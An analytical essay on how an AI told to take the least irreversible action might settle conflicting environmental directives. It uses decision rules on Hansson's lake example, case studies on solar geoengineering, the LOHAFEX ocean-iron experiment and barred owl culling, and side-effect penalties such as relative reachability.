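In Hansson's example, scientists hold three opinions about what adding iron acetate would do, each treated as a case. In case 1, the treatment saves the lake, which would otherwise die. In case 2, the lake recovers by itself. In case 3, it dies whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the land animals, which nobody disputes, as −5, for a total of −17 if both happen. The AI and its two authorities are again not part of Hansson's example.

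| Directive | Case 1: treatment saves the lake | Case 2: treatment is unnecessary | Case 3: treatment fails | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat (water authority) | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Leave alone (wildlife agency) | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The table in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first figure as 5, but the stated values make it −5.)

Under maximin, the AI compares the worst outcomes and leaves the lake alone, because −12 is better than −17.

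To apply minimax regret, the AI subtracts each value from the best one in its column. In case 1, treating the lake is better, so leaving it alone has a regret of 7, the difference between −5 and −12. In cases 2 and 3, leaving it alone is better, and treating has a regret of 5 because the animals suffer without any benefit. The AI treats the lake because treating has the smaller maximum regret, 5 compared with 7.

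### The case for each rule

*The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson 1997) uses maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson argued that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones. Treating the lake could leave it dead and animals poisoned, which is worse than anything that could follow from leaving it alone. Hansson also held that precaution must apply symmetrically. An AI that takes unproven threats to the lake seriously must therefore take the possible failure of the treatment just as seriously.

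Chisholm and Clarke (1993), in *Natural resource management and the Precautionary Principle*, preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people lose by not acting. If the AI leaves the lake alone and case 1 turns out to be true, it loses a lake it could have saved by accepting a much smaller loss. They also favoured "dual purpose" measures, which do some good even if they fail at their main task.

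The economist Harry Clarke later put the argument in general form. In Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, a policy costs C and may prevent a loss of L, with the same three cases as at the lake. Under maximin, nobody should ever adopt the policy if it might fail, because the cost plus the loss is always worse than the loss alone. Under minimax regret, people should adopt it if

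L > 2C

For the lake, L is 12 and C is 5, so the AI treats it. Clarke (2008), in *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change*, compares this kind of choice to buying insurance when the premium is low relative to the possible disaster.

Clarke's general form shows a serious problem with maximin. The AI would leave the lake alone even if the treatment only gave a few deer a mild stomach ache, because a dead lake and a few sick deer are still worse than a dead lake alone. It would also leave the lake alone if scientists were 99% sure that the treatment would save it. At those odds, the average result is about −5.1 with treatment and −12 without it.

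Defenders of maximin have tried to limit it to suitable cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four conditions that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted from John Rawls. The likelihoods must be unknown or very insecure, and the outcomes must be realistic. The decision-makers must care little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. The lake may meet the first two conditions but clearly fails the third. Here maximin guarantees only that nothing worse than the lake's death will happen, and both authorities would care a great deal about doing better than that.

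Maximin has one advantage as a tiebreaker between authorities, which is that the AI doesn't have to decide how much a lake is worth compared with a herd. Losing both is worse than losing one on any scale. The AI needs actual numbers to use minimax regret. If the harm to the animals counted as 7 instead of 5, the largest regrets would be 7 for treating and 5 for leaving alone, and the wildlife agency would win. The two agencies are unlikely to agree on that number, so part of their dispute would become a dispute over what to put in the table. Maximin avoids this at the lake only by ignoring how small the harm to the animals might be.

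Sandin has suggested the less mathematical approach of doing what a cautious person would do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sandin thinks this is often obvious, or at least something people can agree on. But Hansson disagreed with Chisholm and Clarke, even though all three had a cautious decision-maker in mind.

### Neither rule always means restraint

At the lake, maximin agrees with the restraint reading and minimax regret with the protective one. A change in the harm to the animals, or in whether the treatment can fail, is enough to end that agreement.

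| Harm to the animals | Can the treatment fail? | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Leave alone | Treat |
| 5 | No | Treat | Treat |
| 8 | Yes | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 8 | No | Treat | Leave alone |

In the last row, treating the lake brings a certain loss of 8, while leaving it alone could bring a loss of 12, so under maximin the AI treats it. Under minimax regret the AI leaves the lake alone, because the regret would be 8 if treatment proved unnecessary but only 4 if the lake were lost without it.

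In *Incertitude scientifique et décision publique*, Bouglet, Lanzi and Vergnaud (2006) compared versions of maximin and minimising regret that use a range of probabilities. In their model, a government chooses between economic growth and limiting pollution. The two rules usually led to the same choice. When they differed, minimising regret always led to the more cautious choice, meaning the one with the better worst outcome. By that definition, the cautious choice at the lake is to leave it alone, but only maximin leads to that choice.

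One reason Bouglet and colleagues studied regret was to model a politician who expects voters to judge past decisions by what scientists have learned since, as the researchers thought had happened after France's contaminated-blood scandal. An AI doesn't run for election, so this is a poor reason for it to use the rule. Chisholm and Clarke's reason, that lost benefits matter, applies to both politicians and AIs.

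The results also depend on which possibilities the AI includes. If it dismisses case 3 as too far-fetched, the worst outcome of treating becomes −5 and maximin favours the water authority. Hansson accepted that far-fetched scenarios must be excluded and that a principled cutoff is hard to find. The wildlife agency therefore has an incentive to keep the possibility of failure on the list, and the water authority to get it removed. Removing case 3 makes no difference under minimax regret, because treating has the same regret in case 2 as in case 3.

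Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes diverting a stream into the lake, which would save the lake only in case 3 and would dry out a marsh, for a loss of 8. The best result in case 3 is now −8 instead of −12, so the largest regret of treating rises from 5 to 9. Leaving the lake alone still has a largest regret of 7, and diverting the stream has one of 15, so the AI now leaves the lake alone. The wildlife agency could win its case by proposing a bad plan it never expected anyone to adopt. Under maximin, the proposal would not affect the choice.

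Side benefits also affect the two rules differently. If the treatment brings an unrelated good worth 3 in every case, its net cost falls to 2. Clarke shows that this strengthens the case for acting under minimax regret. Under maximin, the AI still leaves the lake alone unless the side benefit exceeds the whole cost, in which case treatment would be worthwhile even if the lake were healthy.

### Bringing in the odds

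Neither rule uses probabilities, so an AI with even rough estimates would be ignoring useful information. Let p be the probability of case 1. Treating gains 7 in that case and loses 5 in the other two, so its average advantage over leaving the lake alone is

7p − 5(1 − p) = 12p − 5

Treating is therefore better on average when p is more than 5/12, or about 42%. If the three cases are equally likely, p is a third, and leaving the lake alone is better, with an average of −8 compared with −9 for treating.

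The answer that equal odds give depends on how the AI groups the cases. It could instead start with two possibilities, that the treatment decides whether the lake survives and that it makes no difference, and give each a probability of one half. If it then splits the probability of no difference evenly between cases 2 and 3, treating scores better, −8 to −9, which reverses the earlier answer without any new information about the lake.

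Using minimax regret amounts to assuming even odds. Clarke gives the expected value rule as p × L > C, which becomes the minimax regret rule, L > 2C, when p is one half. At the lake, an AI that minimises its largest regret therefore acts as if there were an even chance that the treatment is both necessary and effective. This may be a reasonable guess, but the AI should check it against the evidence. If scientists thought the chance was 20%, treating the lake would be hard to defend on grounds of caution.

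Clarke distrusted expected values because the loss may be huge and the probability tiny, and people can rarely estimate their product even roughly. A large enough loss also justifies action at almost any probability, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence justified belief. If the water authority persuaded the AI to count the lake as −1,000, expected value would favour treatment at any p above 0.5%. But minimax regret is no safer from such exaggeration, because with a treatment cost of 5 it favours treatment for any loss above 10.

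The number of lakes matters too. Hansson warned that caution in each local decision can add up to recklessness overall. Suppose an AI manages a hundred lakes, each with a 60% chance of being in case 1 and a 20% chance of being in each of the others. If it applies maximin to one lake at a time, it treats none of them and about eighty die, for a total of −960. If it treats them all, about twenty die and the total is −740, including the harm to the animals. If the lakes' fates are independent, results far from these averages are very unlikely, so an AI that applied maximin to the whole region and set aside remote scenarios would treat every lake.

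### Waiting a season

The economists Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD cites, describe precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. So far the AI has had to treat the lake now or never. Suppose now that it can wait one season, at no cost, and will then know which case is true. In case 1, however, the lake may deteriorate too far in the meantime. Let q be the chance that the treatment can still save it after the season, and assume the AI will be able to tell whether it can.

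In case 1, the AI treats the lake after the season if that can still save it, and otherwise spares the animals. The average result is

q × (−5) + (1 − q) × (−12) = −12 + 7q

In cases 2 and 3 the AI learns that treatment is pointless and gets 0 or −12, which is 5 better than treating now. Waiting therefore gains 5 with probability 1 − p and loses 7(1 − q) with probability p. It is at least as good as treating now if

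p(12 − 7q) ≤ 5

| Probability that treatment is needed and works (p) | Smallest chance of still saving the lake that justifies waiting (q) |
|---|---|
| 5/12 or less | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.29 |
| 0.6 | about 0.52 |
| 0.7 | about 0.69 |
| 0.8 | about 0.82 |
| 0.9 | about 0.92 |

The required q rises quickly as the AI becomes surer that the treatment would work, because the study is then less likely to change the AI's mind and waiting is more likely to lose a lake that could have been saved. When q is zero, waiting amounts to never treating, so the threshold is 5/12 again.

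The restraint reading relies on the option value of waiting, which depends on q, the chance that the lake will still be treatable when the study ends. Whether the AI should hold off therefore depends on how long the study takes. At p = 0.8, waiting for a one-season study is worthwhile if that chance is 90%. If the study takes two seasons and the risk is the same in each, the chance falls to 81%, just below the threshold, and the AI should treat the lake now.

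The calculation also gives the AI's operators a way to set the deadline that the procedural reading lacked. They could ask the scientists when results are likely and how treatable the lake will be by then, and let the AI wait only if the answer meets the threshold. The wildlife agency might not like the outcome, because the calculation can justify a temporary ban on treatment but not a permanent one. Since this example counts no loss from waiting itself, waiting is never worse than a permanent ban, and it is better whenever the lake might need treatment and still be treatable.

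Maximin and minimax regret are little help with this decision. The worst outcome is −12 for both waiting and never treating, so maximin ranks them equally, and both above treating now, even if the lake will almost certainly be beyond help in a month. Under minimax regret, the AI treats at once if there is any chance that the lake will become untreatable, because waiting then has a possible regret of 7. It would do so even if q were 99.9%.

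If the AI can estimate q but has no idea of p, it can compromise by averaging the regret of waiting in case 1, which gives 7(1 − q), and comparing that with the regret of 5 for an unnecessary or useless treatment. This rule favors waiting if q is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. The threshold is the same as for p = 0.5, because the rule is again equivalent to assuming even odds.

### What the invented values leave out

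Hansson's −12 and −5 are assumed values, not measurements. They imply that losing the lake is 2.4 times as bad as the harm to the animals, and the result depends heavily on that ratio. If the harm to the animals were −8 instead of −5, treating now would be better than leaving the lake alone only when p was above two-thirds. The AI could show the authorities how the answer changes with the ratio, but it could not work out the right ratio from the example.

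The numbers are also based on the assumption that the two harms add up. If the lake dies, the animals may lose their drinking water, and it is unclear whether the chemical would then do them much more harm. A study might cost money, mislead the AI or end without an answer, and each would make waiting less attractive.

Averages also hide the AI's attitude to risk. Clarke notes that risk-neutral planners have a reason to wait for information, while risk-averse planners may act early as a kind of insurance. At the lake, risk aversion could favor either treating or waiting, because treatment protects against the loss in case 1 but could also lead to the worst outcome of all.

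Real treatments are harder to put in a table than Hansson's example, in which everyone agrees about the side effects and only the benefit is in doubt. *Marine Geoengineering to Abate Eutrophication in the Baltic Sea* considers dredging, chemical treatment and pumping oxygen-rich water to the sea floor, and finds that all of them carry some environmental risk. Researchers have not studied the long-term effects enough, especially for large projects, and it is uncertain whether the measures would themselves legally count as pollution.

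People may disagree about what a treatment is for. MPR News' *MPCA rules controversial iron treatment can continue on lake* (2012) describes a dispute over Rush Lake in Minnesota, where a local association had been adding tons of powdered iron for several years. The association said the iron would bind phosphorus and improve the water. Audubon Minnesota and other groups worried about fish and birds and asked for an environmental review. They also argued that the real purpose was to reduce curly-leaf pondweed, an aquatic plant, and that this would have required a permit. A panel of the state's pollution agency let the treatment continue. An AI at Rush Lake would have had to decide what counted as success before filling in the first column.

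## Whether doing nothing can be the irreversible choice

Hansson's lake may die if nobody treats it, so leaving it alone can end in a permanent loss. The restraint reading depends on how often this happens in real conflicts, which is a question of fact. An AI told to take the least irreversible action will usually be right to hold off if inaction rarely leads to permanent losses, but not if it often does. Three disputes help to test this: whether to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, whether to put iron into the Southern Ocean, and whether to shoot one kind of owl to save another.

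### Cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would make the Earth slightly more reflective. According to UCLA Law's *Parson Publishes Commentary in Leading Scientific Journal on Solar Geoengineering* (2021), the most likely method is to spray a fine mist of particles into the upper atmosphere. This would lower temperatures but would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify.

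The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, made the idea respectable in a 2006 essay. He started from a conflict between two environmental aims. Sulphur pollution damages people's lungs, but it also reflects sunlight, so cleaning it up lets the planet warm. Crutzen suggested putting a much smaller amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, where it lasts longer and nobody breathes it. Davies and Vinders describe the proposal as a precaution that people hoped never to need.

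No authority has required the use of solar geoengineering, but two treaties support different answers on whether to use it. Under the UN climate convention, states should take precautionary measures against the causes of climate change and "mitigate its adverse effects". Supporters can cite this provision because solar geoengineering might reduce those effects, though opponents can respond that it doesn't address the causes. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed, also on precautionary grounds, that climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should not take place until it has an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small, controlled studies.

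*Implementing the Precautionary Principle for Climate Engineering* (Tedsen and Homann 2013) describes the dispute as one between the unknown risks of climate engineering and the known risks of climate change. This contrast could mislead an AI, because in EU law action against a well-established danger is "prevention", and "precaution" applies only to uncertain dangers. An AI that followed this usage strictly would leave the known risks of warming out of the comparison, and so give more weight to the technology's unknown risks. Much about climate change is also uncertain, including how close various tipping points are, so both dangers would probably count. The operators should still tell the AI that a tiebreaker covers known harms.

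### The arguments for non-use and for research

The case against solar geoengineering starts with its side effects. Tedsen and Homann mention disrupted rainfall, drought, flooding and damage to the ozone layer. A campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes even exploring such "techno-fixes" as a policy option. Governments that joined the agreement would refuse to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it.

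Opposition to research needs a separate argument, because an experiment can be far too small to affect the climate. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) describes a Harvard group's plan to launch a balloon from northern Sweden and release about a kilogram of material. Several Swedish environmental groups objected, as did the Swedish part of the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and the flight did not go ahead. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

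Davies and Vinders identify three worries behind such objections. Institutions that invest in a technique may find it hard not to use it. The public may conclude that technology has solved climate change and lose interest in cutting emissions. Other countries may react to the research as they would to a weapons programme. Davies and Vinders compare the second worry to refusing to study a treatment for lung cancer in case it discourages people from giving up smoking. They do not think these arguments ridiculous, and conclude that EU law can take political risks into account. But proportionality would still apply, and keeping emissions targets legally separate from geoengineering might reduce those risks without a ban on research.

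The case for research starts with the chance that emissions cuts will fall short. According to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, the UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. The editorial *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* stresses that every tenth of a degree raises the risk of passing a tipping point. If an ice sheet starts an unstoppable retreat, later emissions cuts will not restore it on any timescale that matters to people, and not acting would have been the irreversible choice.

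Philosophers disagree about whether people should use geoengineering if the only alternative is a climate catastrophe. Stephen Gardiner argued that it might still be wrong, even if it would do less harm. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argues that people ought to use it, and that possible long-term side effects do not rule it out because climate change also threatens unforeseen long-term harms. This argument is convincing, but it applies only if the choice is forced. While governments can still cut emissions, they have a safer option than either. Davies and Vinders reply that Europe cannot make the rest of the world cut its emissions, so a cautious government should plan for global cuts to fall short. Their reply supports research on geoengineering much more strongly than deployment.

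### Whether precaution picks a side

In "Geoengineering: Symmetric precaution", a November 2021 editorial in *Science*, the legal scholar Edward Parson accepted that opponents of geoengineering research had valid concerns, but thought they framed them in a way that made rejecting research "an axiom, not a conclusion based on evidence". Precaution is symmetric if people examine the danger of leaving a technology undeveloped as carefully as the danger of developing it. Other scholars call the same problem "dueling precautions", because each side has a precautionary argument and neither cancels the other.

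In *Geoengineering and the Precautionary Principle*, Elliott (2010) doubted that the principle could settle the matter, because both the principle and geoengineering take too many forms for any single, simple relationship to hold between them. He thought that many versions of the principle still offer useful lessons, but that most give limited guidance in what he called "self-defeating scenarios", where other ethical principles do better. Some lawyers are more confident. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers found international law points away from solar geoengineering.

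These positions can be reconciled, because existing treaties may favour non-use even if the idea of precaution alone does not. An AI bound by those treaties would have a legal reason to hold off and would not need precaution as a tiebreaker. Without such a rule, Elliott's objection applies, because the AI would first have to choose a version of the principle, and that choice could determine the answer.

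The European Commission's scientific advisers could have applied precaution symmetrically in 2024, but their one-sided report, which Davies and Vinders criticise, left out the risk of facing extreme warming without solar geoengineering. The evidence review behind it also omitted this risk. Davies and Vinders argue that the advisers confused the safety of an outcome with the chance of reaching it. A world with very low emissions would be safe, but relying only on emissions cuts is not safe if the cuts may not happen.

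A separate ethics group recommended a temporary moratorium on large experiments, with constant review. Davies and Vinders did not consider this radical, since most people would want theory and small trials first, but they objected that the group had ignored the possibility that delay would make the technology available too late. Their criticism is fair, although an EU project on responsible solar geoengineering research funded their work. However, it does not show that a comparison including the risks of delay would have favoured experiments.

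### Easy to stop at first, dangerous to stop later

Solar geoengineering would at first be as reversible as its supporters sometimes say. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a government that disliked the results could stop spraying and wait. But if emissions continue, carbon dioxide builds up while the particles hide its effect. Suppose that after forty years the spraying hides 1°C of warming, and then a war stops it. Most of that degree could return within about a decade, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Scientists call this rapid warming *termination shock*. Plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adapt than they would with gradual warming.

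A planned exit would cause slower warming. If governments reduced the spraying evenly over fifty years, the lost cooling would add only 0.2°C per decade, on top of any warming from new emissions. Several countries could also keep aircraft ready in case one of them had to stop. Both safeguards are reasonable, but they require governments to cooperate for longer than most treaties have existed.

Under the restraint reading, an AI that asked each year which choice was least irreversible might refuse to start spraying in the first year, because of the long commitment it could lead to. If somebody else had started, the same AI might refuse to stop in the fortieth year, because stopping suddenly could do permanent damage. Its advice would depend on when it took over. To avoid this, it would have to judge the whole programme, including how to end it, rather than only the next step.

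Declining to use the technology also becomes harder to reverse over time. A government can change its mind a year later, unless a tipping point has passed in between. Refusing to study the technology has a less visible effect: it delays finding out whether spraying is safe, which may take many years. Neither loss is certain, and scientists cannot yet say whether either is more likely than serious harm from the particles.

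Governments have not yet settled the question. ARIA, the British research agency behind *Who decides?* (2026), is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, including work on governance, and reported in November that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. In two studies it funded, politics, strategic competition and state sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate did. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) similarly finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from the technology, while its governance lags behind.

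### Two ministries and twenty tonnes of iron sulphate

In January 2009 two German ministries disagreed about a research ship that was already at sea. The *Polarstern* had left Cape Town on 7 January with 48 scientists, 29 of them from India, to run an experiment called LOHAFEX. Plankton in much of the Southern Ocean grow slowly for lack of iron, so the team wanted to add iron, start a bloom and see whether it carried carbon into the deep sea.

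The Research Ministry was responsible for the project, which Germany had agreed with India in 2007. The Environment Ministry was responsible for nature protection, and Germany then held the presidency of the Convention on Biological Diversity. In *COP 9 Decision IX/16*, adopted in 2008, the convention's parties asked governments, in accordance with the precautionary approach, to ensure that nobody fertilises the ocean until there is an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. They exempted only "small scale scientific research studies within coastal waters", which need a thorough prior assessment and strict control.

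States were more permissive under the London Convention and its protocol, which govern dumping at sea. IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP* records that in October 2008 the parties agreed to allow legitimate scientific research case by case and urged "utmost caution" in assessing it. They did not limit the research to coastal waters.

The Research Ministry suspended the experiment on 13 January and asked for outside opinions. Two scientific institutes expected no lasting effect on the ecosystem, and two institutes of international law also gave opinions. A French marine institute declined, partly because it had no experience with large iron experiments. On 26 January the ministry let the team go ahead. The Federal Environment Ministry (2009) publicly regretted the decision. It objected that the site was not in coastal waters, that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring, and that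 Germany's nature conservation agency had found gaps in the risk assessment.

In Deutscher Bundestag's *Das LOHAFEX-Experiment im südlichen Polarmeer* (2009), the government told opposition members of parliament that opinions differed on whether the biodiversity decision was legally binding and whether the experiment complied with it, and that the parties had never given "coastal waters" a binding definition. The Environment Ministry's argument was more convincing on this point, because even without a binding definition, the term does not cover the open South Atlantic hundreds of kilometres from land, where the ship was. The Research Ministry's stronger defence was the London resolution, whose conditions the government thought the experiment seemed to meet.

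Both ministries claimed to be cautious, and they agreed that iron fertilisation must not become a tool of climate policy. The Environment Ministry feared that the experiment would help create a market for fertilisation. The government answered that small experiments could supply scientific grounds for outlawing the practice. However, the government also worried about its reputation as a research partner and its relations with India. Neither concern has anything to do with precaution, so LOHAFEX is a less pure conflict than the one at the lake.

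### What the iron did

The government understated the dose when it told parliament that the team had added 3 tonnes of iron, in 10 tonnes of iron sulphate, and that this was half the planned amount. *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux* (Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues, 2013) reports two additions, each of 2 tonnes of iron in 10 tonnes of iron sulphate. The form of iron sulphate used is about one-fifth iron by weight, so 10 tonnes contains about 2 tonnes of iron, not 3. The team made the second addition on 14 February, twelve days before the government sent its answer. The full dose was therefore 4 tonnes of iron in 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, the planned amount, spread over 300 square kilometres.

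Chlorophyll, a measure of plankton abundance, roughly doubled, but Martin and colleagues found that no more carbon sank into the deep ocean than in untreated water nearby. The water contained too little silicon for diatoms, the large, heavy algae that had dominated earlier blooms, and small crustaceans ate much of what grew. This negative result was useful because it suggested that adding iron to silicon-poor water is a bad way to store carbon.

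The government had expected any change to the plankton to be local and reversible, and most of the evidence supports this. *Stable Composition of the Nano- and Picoplankton Community* (Thiele, Wolf and colleagues, 2014) reports that the same groups of very small plankton dominated before and during the bloom, and outside the treated patch. Chlorophyll rose from about 0.5 to 1.6 micrograms per litre and then fell back to 0.7. According to The Local's *Controversial German polar experiment fails* (2009), the German institute that ran the experiment said it had left "no trace other than a swarm of well-fed amphipods". The institute had an obvious interest in saying so. The team also watched the patch for less than six weeks, so it could have missed slower effects.

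Neither choice in January 2009 seems to have been irreversible. If the Research Ministry had cancelled the experiment, it would have lost money and goodwill, but scientists could have tried again another year. Suspending the experiment delayed adding the iron by only a few days and allowed time for four expert opinions, which made the delay worthwhile. The opinions did not end the disagreement, and the Research Ministry decided the matter because it had the power to let the experiment proceed.

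A small bloom that fades is weak evidence about the effects of a large programme. The government listed oxygen-poor zones, toxic algae and changes in the mix of species as possible effects of large-scale ocean fertilisation, and a 300-square-kilometre patch could not show whether these would be permanent. Similarly, an AI that treated one bay of Hansson's lake and saw no lasting damage would have learned something about iron acetate, but not whether it could safely treat the whole lake.

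The rules have since become more detailed. In 2010 the London parties adopted a framework for deciding whether a proposal counts as legitimate research. Two years later the American entrepreneur Russ George fertilised part of the Pacific off Canada. Tedsen and Homann thought this arguably broke no international law, because the existing frameworks were non-binding and did not apply directly to private individuals. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted a binding amendment, but by 2025 too few states had accepted it to bring it into force.

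### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

Doing nothing has a more predictable result in the forests of the American Pacific coast. The northern spotted owl lives in old forests that loggers cut down for decades, and the US government listed it as threatened in 1990. It now also competes with the barred owl, a larger and more aggressive bird from eastern North America. Barred owls spread west during the twentieth century, probably helped by trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains. They take over spotted owls' territories and eat much of the same prey.

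The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires the US Fish and Wildlife Service to work for the recovery of the spotted owl, while the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 prohibits killing barred owls without authorisation. The agency administers both laws and can reconcile them legally by issuing permits, but it still has to decide whether to kill members of one protected species to help another.

Government researchers first tested the idea by removing about 2,500 barred owls from five study areas and comparing the spotted owls there with those in similar forest where barred owls remained. In a 2021 paper, they reported that spotted owl numbers fell by 0.2% a year with removals and by 12.1% a year without them. Over thirty years at those rates, 1,000 spotted owls would decline to about 940 with removals and to about 20 without. Rates measured over a few years may not last that long, but the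 difference is large enough to make waiting look dangerous.

In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a strategy that would let trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. That is about 15,000 a year, less than half of one per cent of all barred owls. The precautionary argument for the strategy is that extinction is permanent and the spotted owl has little time left. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, and described the Endangered Species Act as a policy of "institutionalized caution". Under the same law, the caution that stopped the dam now supports a large programme of killing.

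Opponents of shooting barred owls have precautionary arguments too. Shooters might mistake a spotted owl for a barred owl, since the two look alike. Removing a common predator could have unforeseen effects on other wildlife. Barred owls will also keep arriving from surrounding forests, so the shooting may have to continue indefinitely. Animal welfare groups sued to stop the strategy, and in 2025 federal officials cancelled grants for some of the work in California. That October the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to overturn the strategy, which left it in force.

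### Individuals, populations and species

Shooting owls is irreversible for each bird killed. Supporters of the strategy nevertheless regard inaction as the irreversible choice, because they are thinking about the loss of a whole kind of owl. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about which option is irreversible.

| Level | If people shoot barred owls | If people leave them alone |
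|---|---|---|
| Individual | The barred owls they shoot cannot come back | Spotted owls that starve or lose their territories cannot come back |
| Local population | Barred owls return from nearby forests once shooting stops | Spotted owls disappear, and can return only if others survive near enough |
| Species or subspecies | Barred owls remain common | The northern spotted owl may become extinct |

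The restraint reading gives little guidance for individual birds, because either choice leads to deaths that can't be reversed. An AI could count the deaths, and this would probably favour leaving the barred owls alone, since the strategy allows for killing far more of them than there are northern spotted owls. But counting deaths is an ordinary comparison of harms. For the population or the species, inaction is clearly the less reversible choice.

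The two laws do not settle whether to judge irreversible loss by the individual animal or by the species. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act protects each bird from unauthorised killing. The Endangered Species Act also restricts harm to individual animals, but its central aim is to keep species in existence. The word "species" also needs interpreting. The northern spotted owl is one of three subspecies of spotted owl, and the other two live further south. If the northern subspecies died out, a biologist could truthfully say that the species had survived. The act avoids this problem by defining "species" to include subspecies and some distinct populations, but an AI given only the instruction to prevent irreversible loss would have no such definition to follow.

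Conservationists usually judge irreversibility by the population or species. This is practical, because if one death made an action irreversible, almost anything done to an ecosystem would qualify, and the test could not distinguish between options. Fisher and Krutilla made the same assumption when they treated a single animal's death as minor for a species that can still breed. Someone who believes that each animal's life matters for its own sake will object that the test is useful only because it ignores individual animals. That objection has force, but it is a better reason to count the deaths as harms than to change the test. An AI can treat 450,000 dead owls as a very serious harm without calling the strategy irreversible for barred owls as a whole.

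The level at which the AI assesses harm also matters at the lake. The wildlife agency's case for restraint is strongest if the AI considers individual deer, whose deaths are permanent, or the chemical, which stays in the water. If it considers the herd, the harm may be temporary, because deer breed quickly and the survivors could rebuild their numbers, provided the iron acetate stopped poisoning them. The death of the lake would then be the less reversible loss, and the restraint reading would favour treating the lake. But if the AI considers all the lakes in the region, losing one might count as a local loss from which the rest could recover. Each authority could therefore win by choosing the level, so the operators should set it before the AI hears from either of them.

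People can stop either the owl strategy or solar geoengineering, but most of the benefit then disappears because the barred owls return, or the hidden warming does. An AI that scored each year's shooting or spraying as reversible would miss that either programme must continue for decades to succeed. People who abandon the owl programme halfway may have killed 200,000 barred owls and still lost the spotted owl.

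### What three chosen cases can support

The owl case is the strongest evidence that doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Researchers compared forests with and without removals, the loss is already under way, and nobody has found a way to restore a subspecies after its last members die. The claim is plausible but less certain for the climate, because it depends on how fast emissions fall, where the tipping points lie and whether solar geoengineering would work. The claim fails in the LOHAFEX dispute, because the ministry could have cancelled the experiment and allowed another one later. An AI should therefore not assume that waiting keeps every option open.

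We cannot tell from these cases how often that assumption is wrong. They are well known partly because both sides had something serious to lose, so they probably make such conflicts look more common than they are. Estimating the frequency would require a broad sample of disputes between environmental authorities, including routine ones that officials settled quickly, with a record of what each choice made permanent. The study of 88 alleged false alarms does not provide this estimate, because it assessed whether feared risks were real, not whether waiting would have caused a permanent loss.

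Two of the cases also rest on forecasts about what would be permanent, since the northern spotted owl is not extinct and no government has tried to cool the planet with particles. People have had years to argue about both, but an AI controlling a pump under two conflicting directives might have only days, and would have to judge from much weaker evidence whether waiting was irreversible.

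## Whether an AI should prevent all irreversible harm or only avoid causing it

Even an AI that could tell which losses were irreversible would need to know whether the rule covers only the harm it causes or also harm it could prevent. In the forests of the Pacific coast, barred owls are driving out the spotted owl, and the loss will continue if nobody intervenes. If an AI managing those forests had to take the least irreversible action, it might only have to avoid shooting any owls, or it might have to stop the barred owls.

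The restraint reading can be interpreted as a *limit*, meaning that the AI does not itself cause irreversible harm, or as a *goal*, meaning that it keeps irreversible loss as small as possible, whoever causes it. The difference matters only when something other than the AI is also changing the lake, such as a landowner draining it with a digger.

### A penalty for closing off options

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to write restraint as a formula. A program that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly will walk into a vase on the shortest path if nobody mentioned vases when setting the reward, and nobody can list everything that a program should not break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore proposed a general penalty for disrupting the environment:

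total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d is how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β is how heavily that distance counts. The DeepMind researchers preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks are inherently irreversible. With a suitable β, the program goes around the vase, which takes little effort, but still breaks eggs when asked to make an omelette.

Their measure of d is called *relative reachability*. It is the average amount by which the possible states of the world have become harder to reach than they are from the baseline:

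d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. R(x, s) measures how easily the program can get from x to s, on a scale of 0 (it never can) to 1 (it certainly can). An optional discount gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero, so new options never make up for lost ones.

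Suppose an AI's model of a lake has only three states: alive and untreated, alive and treated, and lost. From the untreated lake, the AI can reach all three. Treatment is permanent, so from the treated lake it can reach only the treated and lost states. A lost lake stays lost. Treating the lake removes one of the three states reachable from the untreated lake, so d is 1/3. Losing the lake removes two, so d is 2/3.

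A simpler measure, which many earlier researchers had used, depends only on whether the program can return to the baseline, so both outcomes at the lake would score 1. Krakovna and colleagues showed the danger of this measure with a program that had to push a box out of its way. The program could not restore the exact starting position either way, but pushing the box into a corner left it stuck for good, while pushing it sideways left it movable. The program took the shorter route and jammed the box in the corner under the simpler measure, but took the longer, safer route under relative reachability.

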